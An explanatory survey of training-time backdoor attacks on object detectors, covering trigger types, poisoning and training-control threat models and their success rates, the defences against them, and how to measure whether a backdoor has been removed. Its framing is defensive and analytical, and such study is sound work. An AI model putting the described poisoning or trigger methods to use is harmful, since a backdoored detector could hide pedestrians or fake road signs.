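# Defences Against Training-Time Backdoors in Object Detection Models

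## How object detectors work and what a backdoor does to them

Object detectors find the objects in an image, draw a box around each one and label its class. Developers build them by training neural networks on images in which people have marked the objects, and use them in driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and medical imaging. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in such a network during training and that appears only when the image contains a chosen pattern or object, called the trigger. The network works normally on images without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor.

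Researchers have studied backdoors mainly in image classifiers, which are simpler than detectors, and most known defences were developed for classifiers. Many of these defences work poorly on detectors or cannot run on them. The reasons depend on what a detector computes between the pixels and the final boxes.

### A backdoor in an image classifier

A classifier takes one image, scores every class on its list, and returns the one label with the highest score. An attacker can plant a backdoor in it by doing little more than editing the training data. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class.

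Suppose the classifier sorts photographs of traffic signs and the attacker picks "speed limit 80" as the target. The network learns the normal task from the clean majority of images, and learns from the doctored ones to label signs with the patch as "speed limit 80". It then classifies a stop sign with the patch as a speed limit sign.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger still knows that there is one output to watch, that the attack must produce one of the listed classes, and that the same pattern should push nearly any image towards that class.

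### From candidate boxes to detections

In a street scene with a pedestrian, a parked car and a stop sign, a detector should return three boxes, each with its coordinates, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. But the network itself generates candidate boxes all over the image, often tens of thousands of them, and scores each one for every class. Dozens may cover the pedestrian, differing slightly in position or shape, and far more lie on tarmac and sky.

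To turn the detector's candidates into a usable answer, the software first drops every candidate whose best class score falls below a threshold. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) uses a lenient threshold of 0.05 for its detector, RetinaNet. An application that acts on the detections may use 0.5 or more.

The remaining boxes still include many on the same object, so the next step needs a measure of how much two boxes overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Two boxes 100 pixels wide and 200 high, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU is 0.33.

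Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit (0.5 in RetinaNet), and repeats with the highest-scoring box remaining. In the example, NMS deletes the 20-pixel neighbour and keeps the 50-pixel neighbour as a second pedestrian. Most implementations run NMS separately for each class, so a "person" box and a "car" box on the same spot can both reach the final output.

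Training needs one more piece of machinery. The annotation of the street scene lists three objects, the network emits thousands of candidates, and some rule has to decide which candidates answer for which object. The candidates that the rule assigns to the pedestrian are the pedestrian's matched predictions. Candidates that it assigns to no object count as background. The loss, the number that training drives down, then has two main parts, which Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, write as

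L(detection) = L(localisation) + L(classification).

The localisation loss compares each matched box with its labelled box. The classification loss compares each candidate's class scores with the correct class, or with "no class" if the candidate is background.

### Three families of detector

Two-stage detectors first look for objects and then classify them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the standard example, splits the work between two modules that share most of their layers. The first, the region proposal network, slides over a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that summarises the picture. At every position it evaluates nine reference boxes, or anchors, of three sizes and three shapes, which gives about 20,000 anchors for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. The network gives each anchor a score for containing any object and a correction to its coordinates.

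An anchor counts as positive in training if its IoU with a labelled box is above 0.7, or if it has the highest IoU of any anchor with a labelled box. It counts as negative if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3, and the remaining anchors are not used in training. NMS then reduces the proposals to about 2,000 per image, of which Ren and colleagues used at most 300 at test time. The second module, the classification head, assigns each remaining proposal a class or "background" and adjusts its box again.

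One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes in a single pass. The original YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into 7 by 7 cells and predicts two boxes for each, 98 in all. The cell containing the centre of the pedestrian is responsible for detecting it, and only the box with the higher IoU of that cell's two counts as the match. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 use anchors, as does RetinaNet, which evaluates about 100,000 of them per image. *FCOS* (2019) drops anchors and makes a prediction at every location of the feature map. Locations inside a labelled box count as positive, so a large object can have many matched predictions.

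Transformer-based detectors use the attention mechanism best known from language models. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced DETR, a detector with a fixed number of output slots, called object queries, set well above the number of objects expected in a picture. Each slot returns either a box with a class or "no object". During training, an assignment algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the smallest total mismatch in class and position. All the other slots have to return "no object". A second box on the same object therefore counts as an error, and the network learns not to produce one, so DETR doesn't need non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove duplicates.

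That learned suppression is imperfect. In *DINO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) show a DETR-type model putting three boxes on one boy. Their own detector, also called DINO, reduces such duplicates by training on shifted copies of the labelled boxes. The network has to restore a slightly shifted copy and reject a more strongly shifted one as "no object".

### Mean average precision

Researchers score all these detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a labelled box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects the detector finds.

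Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For example, on a test set with three pedestrians, a detector might return four "person" boxes at confidence 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, with only the third box wrong. Precision is then 1 after the first box, 1 after the second, 2/3 after the third and 3/4 after the fourth, and recall rises by a third at each correct box. The average precision for "person" is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.92. If the same detector gets 0.80 for cars and 0.70 for stop signs, its mean average precision (mAP) over the three classes is 0.81.

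Papers usually report these values as percentages. COCO, a widely used benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, also averages over several IoU thresholds, so a score of 40 on COCO can't be compared directly with a score of 75 on the older PASCAL VOC benchmark at IoU 0.5.

### What an attacker can aim for

The usual list of attack goals comes from *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on poisoned data. Its main experiments used a small chessboard pattern as the trigger and "person" as the target class.

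In a regional misclassification attack (RMA), the trigger changes the class the detector assigns to the object it sits on. With a chessboard sticker on the parked car, the detector reports a person where the car is, in a box of the right size, and still detects the pedestrian and the stop sign correctly. Chan and colleagues planted this behaviour by pasting the trigger into the corner of objects in the training images and changing the objects' class labels but not their box coordinates. In their global version (GMA), one trigger in the corner of the image makes the detector assign the target class to every object, so it reports three people in the street scene.

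In a disappearance attack (ODA), the sticker is on the pedestrian's jacket, and the detector returns only the car and the stop sign. The poisoned training images still show people, but the attacker has deleted their boxes from the annotations. In a generation attack (OGA), the sticker is on empty tarmac, and the detector reports a fourth object, a person who is not there. Chan and colleagues point out that a disappearance attack could cause a self-driving car to hit someone, while a generation attack could make it brake hard for no reason.

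| Goal | Output for the street scene | Change to the training labels | Success rate in BadDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification (RMA) | pedestrian, stop sign, car reported as a person | new class for the triggered object | 59–88% |
| Global misclassification (GMA) | all three reported as persons | new class for every object | 47–76% |
| Disappearance (ODA) | car, stop sign | triggered object's box deleted | 55–80% |
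| Generation (OGA) | all three, plus a person who does not exist | new box added around the trigger | 95–98% |

The last column shows the attack success rate (ASR), which is how often the attacker achieved the goal, as a range over both detectors and the benchmarks. Generation is the easiest goal because the network only has to memorise what the trigger looks like. Disappearance requires the trigger to cancel the evidence of a real object. Covering part of the pedestrian with the sticker does not explain this effect, since the same patch made fewer than 5% of objects vanish on clean detectors. The distance between the trigger and the objects it has to affect makes global misclassification harder.

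The disappearance experiments also show that an average over classes can hide a large drop in one class. On COCO, Faster R-CNN's average precision for persons fell from 56.8 on clean images to 11.2 on triggered ones, but its mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9 to 36.1.

These goals are still current. *ODPure* (2026) describes misclassification, disappearance and generation as the attack behaviours to consider, though it abbreviates misclassification as OMA. The conditions for the attacks have changed, however. BadDet's disappearance attack removes objects of one class, whereas later untargeted versions remove any object that carries the trigger. AnywhereDoor, which *DETOUR* (2026) reviews, can cause either misclassification or disappearance with a single trigger at any position.

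Misclassification attacks replace the true class less reliably than the BadDet figures suggest. When Dunnett and colleagues ran that attack on COCO for *BadDet+*, the three detectors they trained reported the target class on more than 99% of triggered objects. But the detectors also still reported the true class on 45 to 76% of triggered objects, depending on the detector. *BadDet+* calls this share the true detection rate (TDR). In those cases, the parked car would be reported as both a person and a car, with one box on top of the other. The harm depends on how the downstream software handles two contradictory boxes.

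*Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) dropped the idea of a particular victim object. Its attacks assume control of the training process, not just of some data, and the trigger can be a natural object such as a basketball.

One variant, SPONGE, fills the output with false boxes. Training raises the score for "some object here" on background regions, raises class scores so that more boxes pass the threshold, and shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less and NMS deletes fewer of them. The pedestrian, the car and the stop sign are lost among the false detections, and the system slows down because NMS has to compare so many boxes. The other variant, BLINDING, makes the detector score every region as background, so it misses all three objects. On PASCAL VOC, the attacks could reduce Faster R-CNN's performance by about 99.9%.

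In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call cases like these, where one trigger disturbs detections across the whole image, scene-level attacks. BadDet's global misclassification also fits that description.

### Why the detector's structure matters for defence

Wang and colleagues note that classifier defences tacitly assume one label per image. In the street scene, a defender has to deal with thousands of candidates, and changing one affects the others through matching and NMS. The attack goals also require different changes to the scores. Misclassification succeeds as soon as a wrong class scores above the threshold on one of the car's candidates. The true class's score need not fall, which is why the double detections occur. Disappearance requires every candidate on the pedestrian to stay below the threshold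 for every class.

A repair therefore has to lower the scores of wrong predictions and raise the scores of correct ones, usually without the defender knowing which attack was used. It also has to keep the boxes in place, since a detection with the correct class in the wrong location still counts as a miss.

Disappearance attacks pose a separate problem for defences because the attacker's target is the absence of an output. A common classifier defence takes each class in turn and searches for a small pattern that drives images towards it, but making a pedestrian disappear does not move it towards any of those classes. *BadDet+* (Dunnett et al.) treats disappearance as misclassification with "background" as the target. This is literally true for Faster R-CNN and DETR, which have an explicit background output. FCOS, YOLO and DINO score each class independently and have background only in the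 sense that all the scores are low, so a pedestrian hidden by the attack scores like a patch of empty road.

The loss is also a problem, because most of its terms come from background candidates. *Foreground-Background Imbalance Problem in Deep Object Detectors* (2020) reports that anchor-based one-stage detectors have roughly 100 matched candidates to 100,000 background ones. Suppose a detector gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 for each background candidate but only 0.1 for each matched one. The standard cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is then about 0.105 per background candidate and 2.3 per matched candidate, which gives totals of 10,500 and 230. Background would contribute 98% of the loss even though the detector already classifies it well.

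Designers have long corrected for this imbalance. Faster R-CNN trains its proposal network on a sample of 256 anchors per image, up to half of them positive. The original YOLO halves the weight of the confidence loss for boxes without an object, and DETR divides the "no object" term by ten. The focal loss of Lin and colleagues multiplies each term by (1 − p)², where p is the predicted probability of the right answer. In the example, this cuts the background total to about 105 and leaves the matched candidates with 187.

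All of these corrections balance objects against background, and none singles out one object. If a defender fine-tunes the detector on a picture in which only the pedestrian carries a suspected trigger, the loss still sums over the car, the stop sign and the road. These other terms can dilute the part of the update that concerns the pedestrian. In their fine-tuning paper, Dunnett and colleagues give this dilution as a reason why the standard detection loss works poorly for repairing the detector's behaviour on individual objects. Fine-tuning can lower the loss without removing the backdoor.

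## What the attacker and the defender are assumed to control

A threat model states what the attacker and the defender are each assumed to control and know. How firmly a backdoor is embedded in a detector depends partly on what the attacker could access during training, and the options for dealing with it depend on how much of the finished detector the defender can inspect. Threat models differ widely, so two papers can report similar success rates for defences tested against attackers of very different strength.

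### Poisoned training data

Some attackers can alter training images but not the annotations. For example, a company might collect street photographs from the web and have its own staff draw and label the boxes. If an attacker slips doctored photographs into the collection, the labels will still be correct, so checking them won't reveal the attack. Align, a 2023 attack that Dunnett and colleagues retested for *BadDet+*, needs only this access. The detector learns from the doctored images to associate the trigger with background, and may then overlook a pedestrian who carries it.

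A company that outsources annotation and checks its images for tampering may still face an attacker who can change labels but not pixels. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) assumes this kind of attacker, so the trigger has to be something the images already contain. The trigger it uses is a spatial relation between two objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead, which occurs in 1,779 of the 118,287 training images in COCO (1.5%). YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 detectors trained on the altered labels reported such a person as a stop sign or missed the person, depending on the attack.

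Zhao and colleagues then filmed nine test videos. Both attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time in six videos that varied the light, distance and viewing angle, and above 95% of the time in three videos where the umbrella's position kept changing. But the attacker can't add examples, and the attack works only if the chosen relation appears in more than about 0.9% of the training images.

Most data-poisoning attacks on detectors, including those in BadDet, change both images and labels. Developers face this risk when they train on a dataset from an untrusted source. Zhang, Liang and Li (2024) built the defence in *Towards Robust Object Detection* against such an attacker, who can manipulate part of the data but not the architecture, the loss or the training settings. UBA, a 2023 attack, uses the same access to make objects of any class disappear.

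### Control of the training run

Training a detector takes a lot of computing power, and many organisations leave it to an outside service or run it on rented machines. An attacker who controls the training run can change the loss as well as the data. *BadDet+*, published in January 2026, describes such an attack, which penalises the detector during training whenever it still recognises the true class of a triggered object.

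Dunnett and colleagues compared this attack with earlier ones that only poison data. The trigger was a blue square, at most 24 pixels wide, in the middle of an object. The table gives the percentage of triggered COCO objects whose true class the detector no longer reported.

| Disappearance attack | What the attacker changes | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align | images | 33.4 | 38.2 | 32.2 |
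| Align with varied trigger sizes | images | 55.2 | 61.9 | 79.9 |
| UBA | images and labels | 28.7 | 44.4 | 97.9 |
| UBA with boxes deleted | images and labels | 35.1 | 39.7 | 97.4 |
| BadDet+ | images, labels and loss | 97.0 | 98.5 | 97.6 |

Access to the loss makes a large difference on FCOS and Faster R-CNN. DINO is an exception, because UBA hid nearly every object by poisoning data alone. The attacks also differ in how much they reduce clean accuracy. BadDet+ lowered the clean mAP of FCOS and Faster R-CNN by about one point, while UBA lowered that of Faster R-CNN from 37.0 to 20.4. All five attacks lowered DINO's clean mAP by between 6 and 12 points, from a baseline of 50.4. A buyer who knew the published score of a clean DINO could notice a drop of that size.

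Dunnett and colleagues tested whether earlier attackers had poisoned too little data by raising the share of poisoned examples in the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset. UBA hid more signs at higher rates but lost clean accuracy, and it did not match BadDet+ at any rate. BadDet's misclassification attack produced double detections. These faded on DINO and YOLOv5 once the attacker had poisoned more than half of the images, a share that few attackers could alter in somebody else's dataset. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, some double detections remained even at 100%.

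Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to the same dilution that hampers repair. Once the attacker deletes a pedestrian's box, the candidates on that pedestrian count as background and contribute very little to the loss. Misclassification avoids this because the pedestrian stays a labelled object. The attack works best on detectors such as DINO that match each object with a single candidate, because that candidate then receives the whole training signal for the false label.

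In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues conclude that disappearance attacks need control of the training process to work reliably. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao and colleagues made people disappear by changing labels alone, which suggests that this conclusion is too broad. The two tests aren't directly comparable, though. *CIS-BA* hides people in one large and distinctive arrangement, on YOLO detectors, whereas the comparison in *BadDet+* tests whether a small square can hide objects of any class. The *BadDet+* finding probably holds for that harder task but not for data poisoning in general.

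Attack strength matters when judging a defence. If an undefended attack hides only 30% of triggered objects, a defence that lowers the figure to 5% may have removed a backdoor that the detector had barely learned. A reduction from 97% to 5% would be much stronger evidence that the defence works.

### Downloaded models and tuned add-ons

Anyone who downloads a detector from a model hub, a website for sharing trained networks, depends on whoever trained it and usually can't inspect the training data. In *AnywhereDoor*, Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who completely controls training and then distributes the model this way. By choosing among different triggers at run time, the attacker can make the detector miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that aren't there. Each kind of effect can apply to all classes, and the first two can instead be limited to one selected class.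 Counting each choice of classes separately, this gives 384 possible effects for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and 6,324 for the 80 classes of COCO.

Lu and colleagues found that the broad effects worked best. Removing all objects succeeded 95 to 100% of the time across three detectors and both datasets. Removing only one chosen class succeeded about 55% of the time on COCO, and turning one chosen class into another succeeded 31 to 60% of the time. The trigger is a faint pattern that repeats across the whole image, so a sticker would not work. The attacker has to edit the image digitally, for example by tampering with the video stream between camera and detector, which requires run-time access separate from any access during training.

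Open-vocabulary detectors give attackers a newer opportunity. A detector of this kind, such as Grounding DINO, takes the names of the wanted objects as text and can look for classes absent from its training labels, whereas an ordinary detector is limited to a fixed list of classes. Users can adapt an open-vocabulary detector to a special task by prompt tuning, which leaves the large model's weights unchanged and trains only a small set of additional inputs, the learned prompts, that the model processes together with the image and the text.

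*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) considers a user who has a few hundred annotated images and pays an outside party to tune the detector. The paper shows that the outside party can hide a backdoor in the prompts and in a small network that adjusts them to each image. The tuned detector misclassifies or misses objects with the trigger. On clean images, it does better at the user's task than the original model, so comparing the two models' performance on those images would not reveal the backdoor.

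The backdoor is in the add-on, and the large model's weights never change, so a defender who inspects or repairs only those weights will miss it. Deleting the add-on would remove the backdoor but also the adaptation.

### Triggers in the physical world

An attacker who cannot edit the input image needs a trigger that a camera can pick up from different distances and angles and in changing light. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reported that earlier attacks performed well only in the digital world. It obtained better results in the physical world with a trigger that changes size with the object, as it would when a car approaches a sign.

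Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, tested attacks on videos from moving cars and drones, with real objects as triggers on traffic signs and vehicles. The common method of digitally pasting triggers into training images did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors, although it does on classifiers. Their own method, MORPHING, succeeded even when the poisoned images had correct labels. In their demonstration videos, detectors mistake give-way and 80 km/h signs with the trigger for 110 km/h signs, classify cars as motorcycles, and miss stop signs and T-junction signs altogether. Doan and colleagues also found the defences they tried inadequate.

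Dunnett and colleagues got a different ranking when they repeated part of this work on real traffic signs from the same group's dataset. BadDet's misclassification attack, planted entirely with digital triggers, made detectors report the false class on 73 to 98% of the real signs, depending on the detector and the trigger's position. MORPHING reached only 14 to 77%. But on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, the detectors trained with BadDet also reported the true class on more than 80% of the signs. Whether such an attack succeeds in the real world depends on how one counts these double detections, which may explain part of the disagreement.

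Disappearance attacks transferred less well from digital to real triggers. BadDet+ hid 84 to 98% of signs with digital triggers and 60 to 85% of signs with real ones. UBA hid at most 38% of signs with real triggers, and fewer than 1% on Faster R-CNN. Physical disappearance attacks are therefore possible, but in these tests they were dependable only when the attacker controlled the training.

The choice of trigger has since widened. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) uses a particular T-shirt as the trigger, which hides its wearer from the detector. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin and colleagues (2024) used temperature as the trigger for detectors that work on thermal infrared images, and reached success rates of up to 98% at a traffic intersection and in a car park.

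*DETOUR* tests how the trigger's position affects backdoor attacks on DETR. Conventional patches that the detector had learned in the top-left corner succeeded only about 4% of the time on average across 144 positions in the image. The paper's own attack uses an ordinary mug as the trigger, and DETR learns to respond to it at different sizes, positions and viewing angles.

These developments weaken the assumption behind some defences that a defender can reasonably search for patches alone. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US government research programme on backdoors, argues that most triggers for detectors are patches, because a patch can go on a physical object, while a pattern across the whole image would require changing the entire scene.

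However, a trigger can be a relation between two objects, such as a person under an umbrella, rather than a patch, and that relation stays the same if the umbrella is replaced. Zhao and colleagues report that their backdoored detectors evaded three defences, including Django, which searches for triggers, and Detector Cleanse, which screens images. *Phantom* also uses interactions between physical objects as triggers. It acts on non-maximum suppression (NMS) and can cause wrong classes, misplaced boxes, and objects that appear or disappear.

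### What the defender can see

To repair a detector, the defender must be able to change its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning and neuron pruning normally also need a small set of clean images. The adversarial fine-tuning method of Dunnett and colleagues has the same requirements, and assumes that the defender has a limited number of clean, labelled images but no example of the trigger. These assumptions fit a company that has downloaded a model and can collect and label some images of its own.

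Zhang, Liang and Li likewise give the defender the weights and a small labelled clean set, but their method works only on two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. Later papers differ on what data the method needs. *BadDet+* states that it uses only clean data, while Dunnett and colleagues state in their fine-tuning paper that it also needs backdoor data. Zhang, Liang and Li list only clean data among the defender's resources, but they define successful removal partly by the detector's behaviour on a validation set with triggers, which may explain the confusion.

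A defender with the weights can also inspect the detector without repairing it. ODSCAN and Django do this by trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, ODSCAN starts from the model and a few clean images. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that both methods require training data. Both accounts can be correct if the clean images come from the training set, but a buyer without access to that set would need to find substitute images.

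DistScan, the inspection method of Wang and colleagues, needs the detector's raw predictions from before NMS, a small clean set, and the number of objects of each class in the training data, but not the detector's weights. Wang and colleagues note that many published models document these class counts even when the data stay private. Relying on that documentation is riskier when the supplier is the suspect, because an attacker who controls training may also write it. The raw predictions may also be hard to get, because an online service would normally return only the final boxes.

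A defender who sees only those final boxes and their scores can't repair the detector and has to work on the images instead. Zhang and colleagues designed their screening method, TRACE, for customers of such a service. It needs no training images. The defender combines each incoming image with publicly available pictures of backgrounds and objects to see how the detections change.

*ODPure* restricts the defender more than any other defence discussed here. The defender knows nothing about the attack, has no training data or example of the trigger, and can only submit images to the detector and read the results. The defender must also clean every image before the detector receives it, which adds work and requires tools including a separate image-restoration model.

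### What the defender assumes about the attack

Besides assuming a level of access, many defences rely on a guess about the attacker's goal, and a wrong guess can make them useless. Detector Cleanse, which Chan and colleagues proposed together with the BadDet attacks, needs access only to the detector's outputs and some clean data, but Zhang and colleagues object that it presumes detailed knowledge of the attack, which a real defender would not have.

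Zhang, Liang and Li restrict their defence to disappearance attacks. Dunnett and colleagues allow for misclassification or disappearance attacks and assume the defender does not know which to expect. They exclude generation attacks because their method repairs the detector's behaviour on objects that exist.

Trigger inversion is easier under the further assumption that the backdoor turns one victim class into one target class. Even then, COCO's 80 classes give 80 × 79 = 6,320 ordered pairs, far too many to search each one thoroughly. ODSCAN first picks out a few suspicious-looking pairs and searches only those.

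Dunnett and colleagues point out that ODSCAN and Django both assume a specific victim class, while BadDet, UBA, Align and BadDet+ train the detector to respond to the trigger on objects of any class, so there is no single victim class for the defences to find. Scene-level attacks depart further from the assumption, and Wang and colleagues found that ODSCAN failed on them. ODSCAN also searches only for solid-colour patches, which excludes chessboard triggers.

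A defence can also depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Zhang, Liang and Li look for disagreement between the two modules of Faster R-CNN, reasoning that a backdoor usually sits mainly in one of them. They assume the attacker only poisons data. The *Detector Collapse* attacks rely on control of training and corrupt both the classification and box-regression branches. Wang and colleagues argue that this removes the disagreement the method depends on.

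The table below lists what each defence needs. "None" in the last column means that the method makes no explicit assumption about the attacker's goal or victims, though it may still fail against some attacks.

| Defence | Use | Access to the detector | Data | Assumption about the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | repair | weights | small clean labelled set | none |
| Neuron pruning | repair | weights and neuron activity, mostly in convolutional networks | small clean set | none |
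| Module reset by Zhang, Liang and Li | inspection and repair | weights of a two-stage detector | small clean labelled set | disappearance, planted through data only |
| Adversarial fine-tuning by Dunnett and colleagues | repair | weights | small clean labelled set | misclassification or disappearance of individual objects of any class |
| ODSCAN | inspection | weights | a few clean images | patch trigger, specific victim class |
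| Django | inspection | weights | training images | specific victim class |
| DistScan by Wang and colleagues | inspection | raw predictions before NMS | small clean set, class counts of the training data | none |
| Detector Cleanse | screening | final outputs | clean images | details of the attack known |
| TRACE by Zhang and colleagues | screening | final outputs | public images | none |
| *ODPure* | cleaning of images | final outputs | none | none |

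## How to measure whether a backdoor has been removed

Researchers who test a repair method plant the backdoor themselves. They apply the method to the compromised detector without giving it access to the trigger, then add the trigger to test images and count the detector's detections. A company that repairs a downloaded detector can't test it on triggered images because it doesn't have the trigger. It can measure accuracy on clean images, but it has to rely on published results to judge whether the repair removes backdoors, and those results depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

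| Measure | Formula | IoU threshold | After a good repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, misclassification | triggered objects detected as the target class ÷ all triggered objects | 0.5 | near 0 |
| ASR, disappearance | triggered objects not detected as their true class ÷ all triggered objects | 0.5 | near a clean detector's miss rate |
| ASR, generation | triggers with a target-class box on them ÷ all triggers | 0.5 | near 0 |
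| TDR | triggered objects detected as their true class ÷ all triggered objects | 0.5 | near a clean detector's detection rate |
| Poisoned mAP | average precision on triggered images, averaged over classes | 0.5 in BadDet | near clean mAP |
| RmAP | clean mAP after repair ÷ clean mAP before repair | as for clean mAP (0.5 to 0.95 in BadDet+) | near 1 |

### Attack success rate

The definition of the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker's aim. *BadDet*, by Chan and colleagues, defined the first such rates for detectors, and the table uses its formula for generation. The formulas for misclassification and disappearance follow *BadDet+*, by Dunnett and colleagues. For misclassification, Chan and colleagues leave out objects that already belong to the target class. If the target is "person", a detector should report a pedestrian with a sticker as a person whether or not it has a backdoor.

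The choice of 0.5 as the IoU threshold matters little. When Dunnett and colleagues raised it, the success rates of their attack stayed stable up to 0.8 and then fell.

The confidence threshold can matter more, at least after a partial repair. In BadDet, a box had to score above 0.5 to count, and the trigger pushed average confidence from above 0.75 to below 0.22, so the disappearances were clear-cut. But if a repair raised a hidden pedestrian's score from 0.10 to 0.45, the backdoor would be weaker and the ASR at a threshold of 0.5 would not change.

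The disappearance formula also counts some things that aren't disappearances. A pedestrian whom the detector reports as a dog counts as a success for the attacker, since the true class is missing. So does any object the detector would have missed even without the trigger. If a clean detector finds 88 of 100 traffic signs, even a perfect repair would leave an ASR of about 12%. Testing the same triggered images on a clean detector, as Chan and colleagues did, is a useful control.

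Other papers use "ASR" for different quantities. *DETOUR* describes ASR as a percentage of objects, but its formulas count images. A misclassification attack succeeds on an image if at least one object gets the target label, and a disappearance attack aimed at one class succeeds only if every object of that class vanishes. If an image has four such objects and the trigger works on each independently with a probability of 30%, the success rate per object is 30% for both attacks, but the rate per image is 76% for misclassification and 0.8% for disappearance.

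*DETOUR* also treats an object as detected if any box covers it, whatever the label, so a pedestrian reported as a dog does not count as having disappeared.

Zhao and colleagues use a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger and measure the backdoor's success by video frame. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so success in 98% of frames is weaker evidence than success in 98% of separate encounters. Zhao and colleagues also measure the false trigger rate, which is the share of frames without the trigger relation in which the backdoor fires. This measure would be useful elsewhere.

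### Why a low success rate is not enough

For disappearance attacks, the true detection rate (TDR) contains no new information. The detector either reports the true class or it doesn't, so

ASR = 1 − TDR.

If 30 of 100 triggered pedestrians are still detected, TDR is 30% and ASR is 70%.

For misclassification, ASR and TDR can both be high because a detector can give the same object both the correct label and the attacker's label. These double detections are the basis of Dunnett and colleagues' first criticism of earlier work. On COCO with FCOS, BadDet's attack had an ASR of 99.45% and a TDR of 75.94%, so at least 75% of the objects must have received both labels. The BadDet+ attack had almost the same ASR on the same detector, 99.28%, but a TDR of 2.78%, a difference that ASR alone would not show.

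The same problem affects the evaluation of defences. Suppose a backdoor makes a detector classify stop signs with a sticker as "speed limit 80", and a researcher tests two repairs on 100 such signs. Repair A damages the network so badly that it misses most objects, while Repair B weakens the link between the sticker and the false label.

| | Signs reported as "speed limit 80" (ASR) | Signs reported as "stop" (TDR) | Clean mAP | RmAP |
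|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 95 | 40 | 60 | – |
| Repair A | 10 | 8 | 21 | 0.35 |
| Repair B | 10 | 85 | 57 | 0.95 |

Both repairs cut the ASR from 95% to 10%, but after repair A, a car would miss 92 of the 100 signs. In a disappearance attack, this failure would have been obvious, because a TDR of 8% would have meant an ASR of 92%. In misclassification and generation attacks, a low ASR can hide the failure, because a detector that reports nothing also reports no false labels or phantom objects.

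In this example, the clean mAP also shows the problem with repair A. It would not do so for a repair that made the detector miss only signs with the sticker. Such a repair could have an ASR of 10%, an RmAP of 0.97 and a TDR of 8%, and only the TDR would show that it had turned a misclassification backdoor into a disappearance backdoor.

Blinding is also a problem in practice. In Dunnett and colleagues' fine-tuning paper, heavy pruning lowered the misclassification ASR because the detectors were collapsing, and the TDR did not improve.

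ASR and TDR together still don't determine how many signs have the correct label and no false one. After repair B, that number could be anywhere from 75 to 85, depending on how many of the 10 false labels are on signs that also have the correct label.

The TDR before repair also matters. On traffic signs with the trigger in random positions, FCOS had an initial TDR of 67% under BadDet's attack and 17% under BadDet+. A TDR of 70% after repair would be a large improvement for BadDet+ and almost none for BadDet.

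The equivalent of TDR in classifier research is recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, tested 16 repair methods against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. The two methods with the most consistently low ASR still did poorly at restoring the correct label. Disabling a backdoor is apparently easier than recovering correct predictions, even when each image has only one label.

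### What poisoned mAP mixes together

Readers can interpret poisoned mAP only if they know which labels the researchers scored against. For their misclassification attack on Faster R-CNN with COCO images, Chan and colleagues computed an mAP of 56.7 against the attacker's labels and 5.3 against the true ones. The high first score and the low second score both show that the attack worked. Defenders are interested in the second score, which should rise after a repair.

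Dunnett and colleagues also make a second criticism, of using this score for disappearance attacks. UBA's reputation came from its low poisoned mAP, but they got quite different results when they counted the objects that had actually vanished.

| Detector | UBA: poisoned mAP | UBA: ASR (%) | BadDet+: poisoned mAP | BadDet+: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 4.89 | 28.65 | 0.26 | 96.95 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.35 | 0.07 | 98.46 |
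| DINO | 0.19 | 97.88 | 0.86 | 97.59 |

On FCOS, a detector scored near zero but still found 71% of the triggered objects, because of how average precision is calculated. Every false box that ranks above a correct one lowers the precision at that point, and a second box on an object that already has one counts as false. Suppose a detector finds every stop sign in a test set, but four false boxes come just before each correct one in the confidence ranking. Precision is then 1/5 at the first correct box, 2/10 at the second, and so on, so the average precision is only 0.20.

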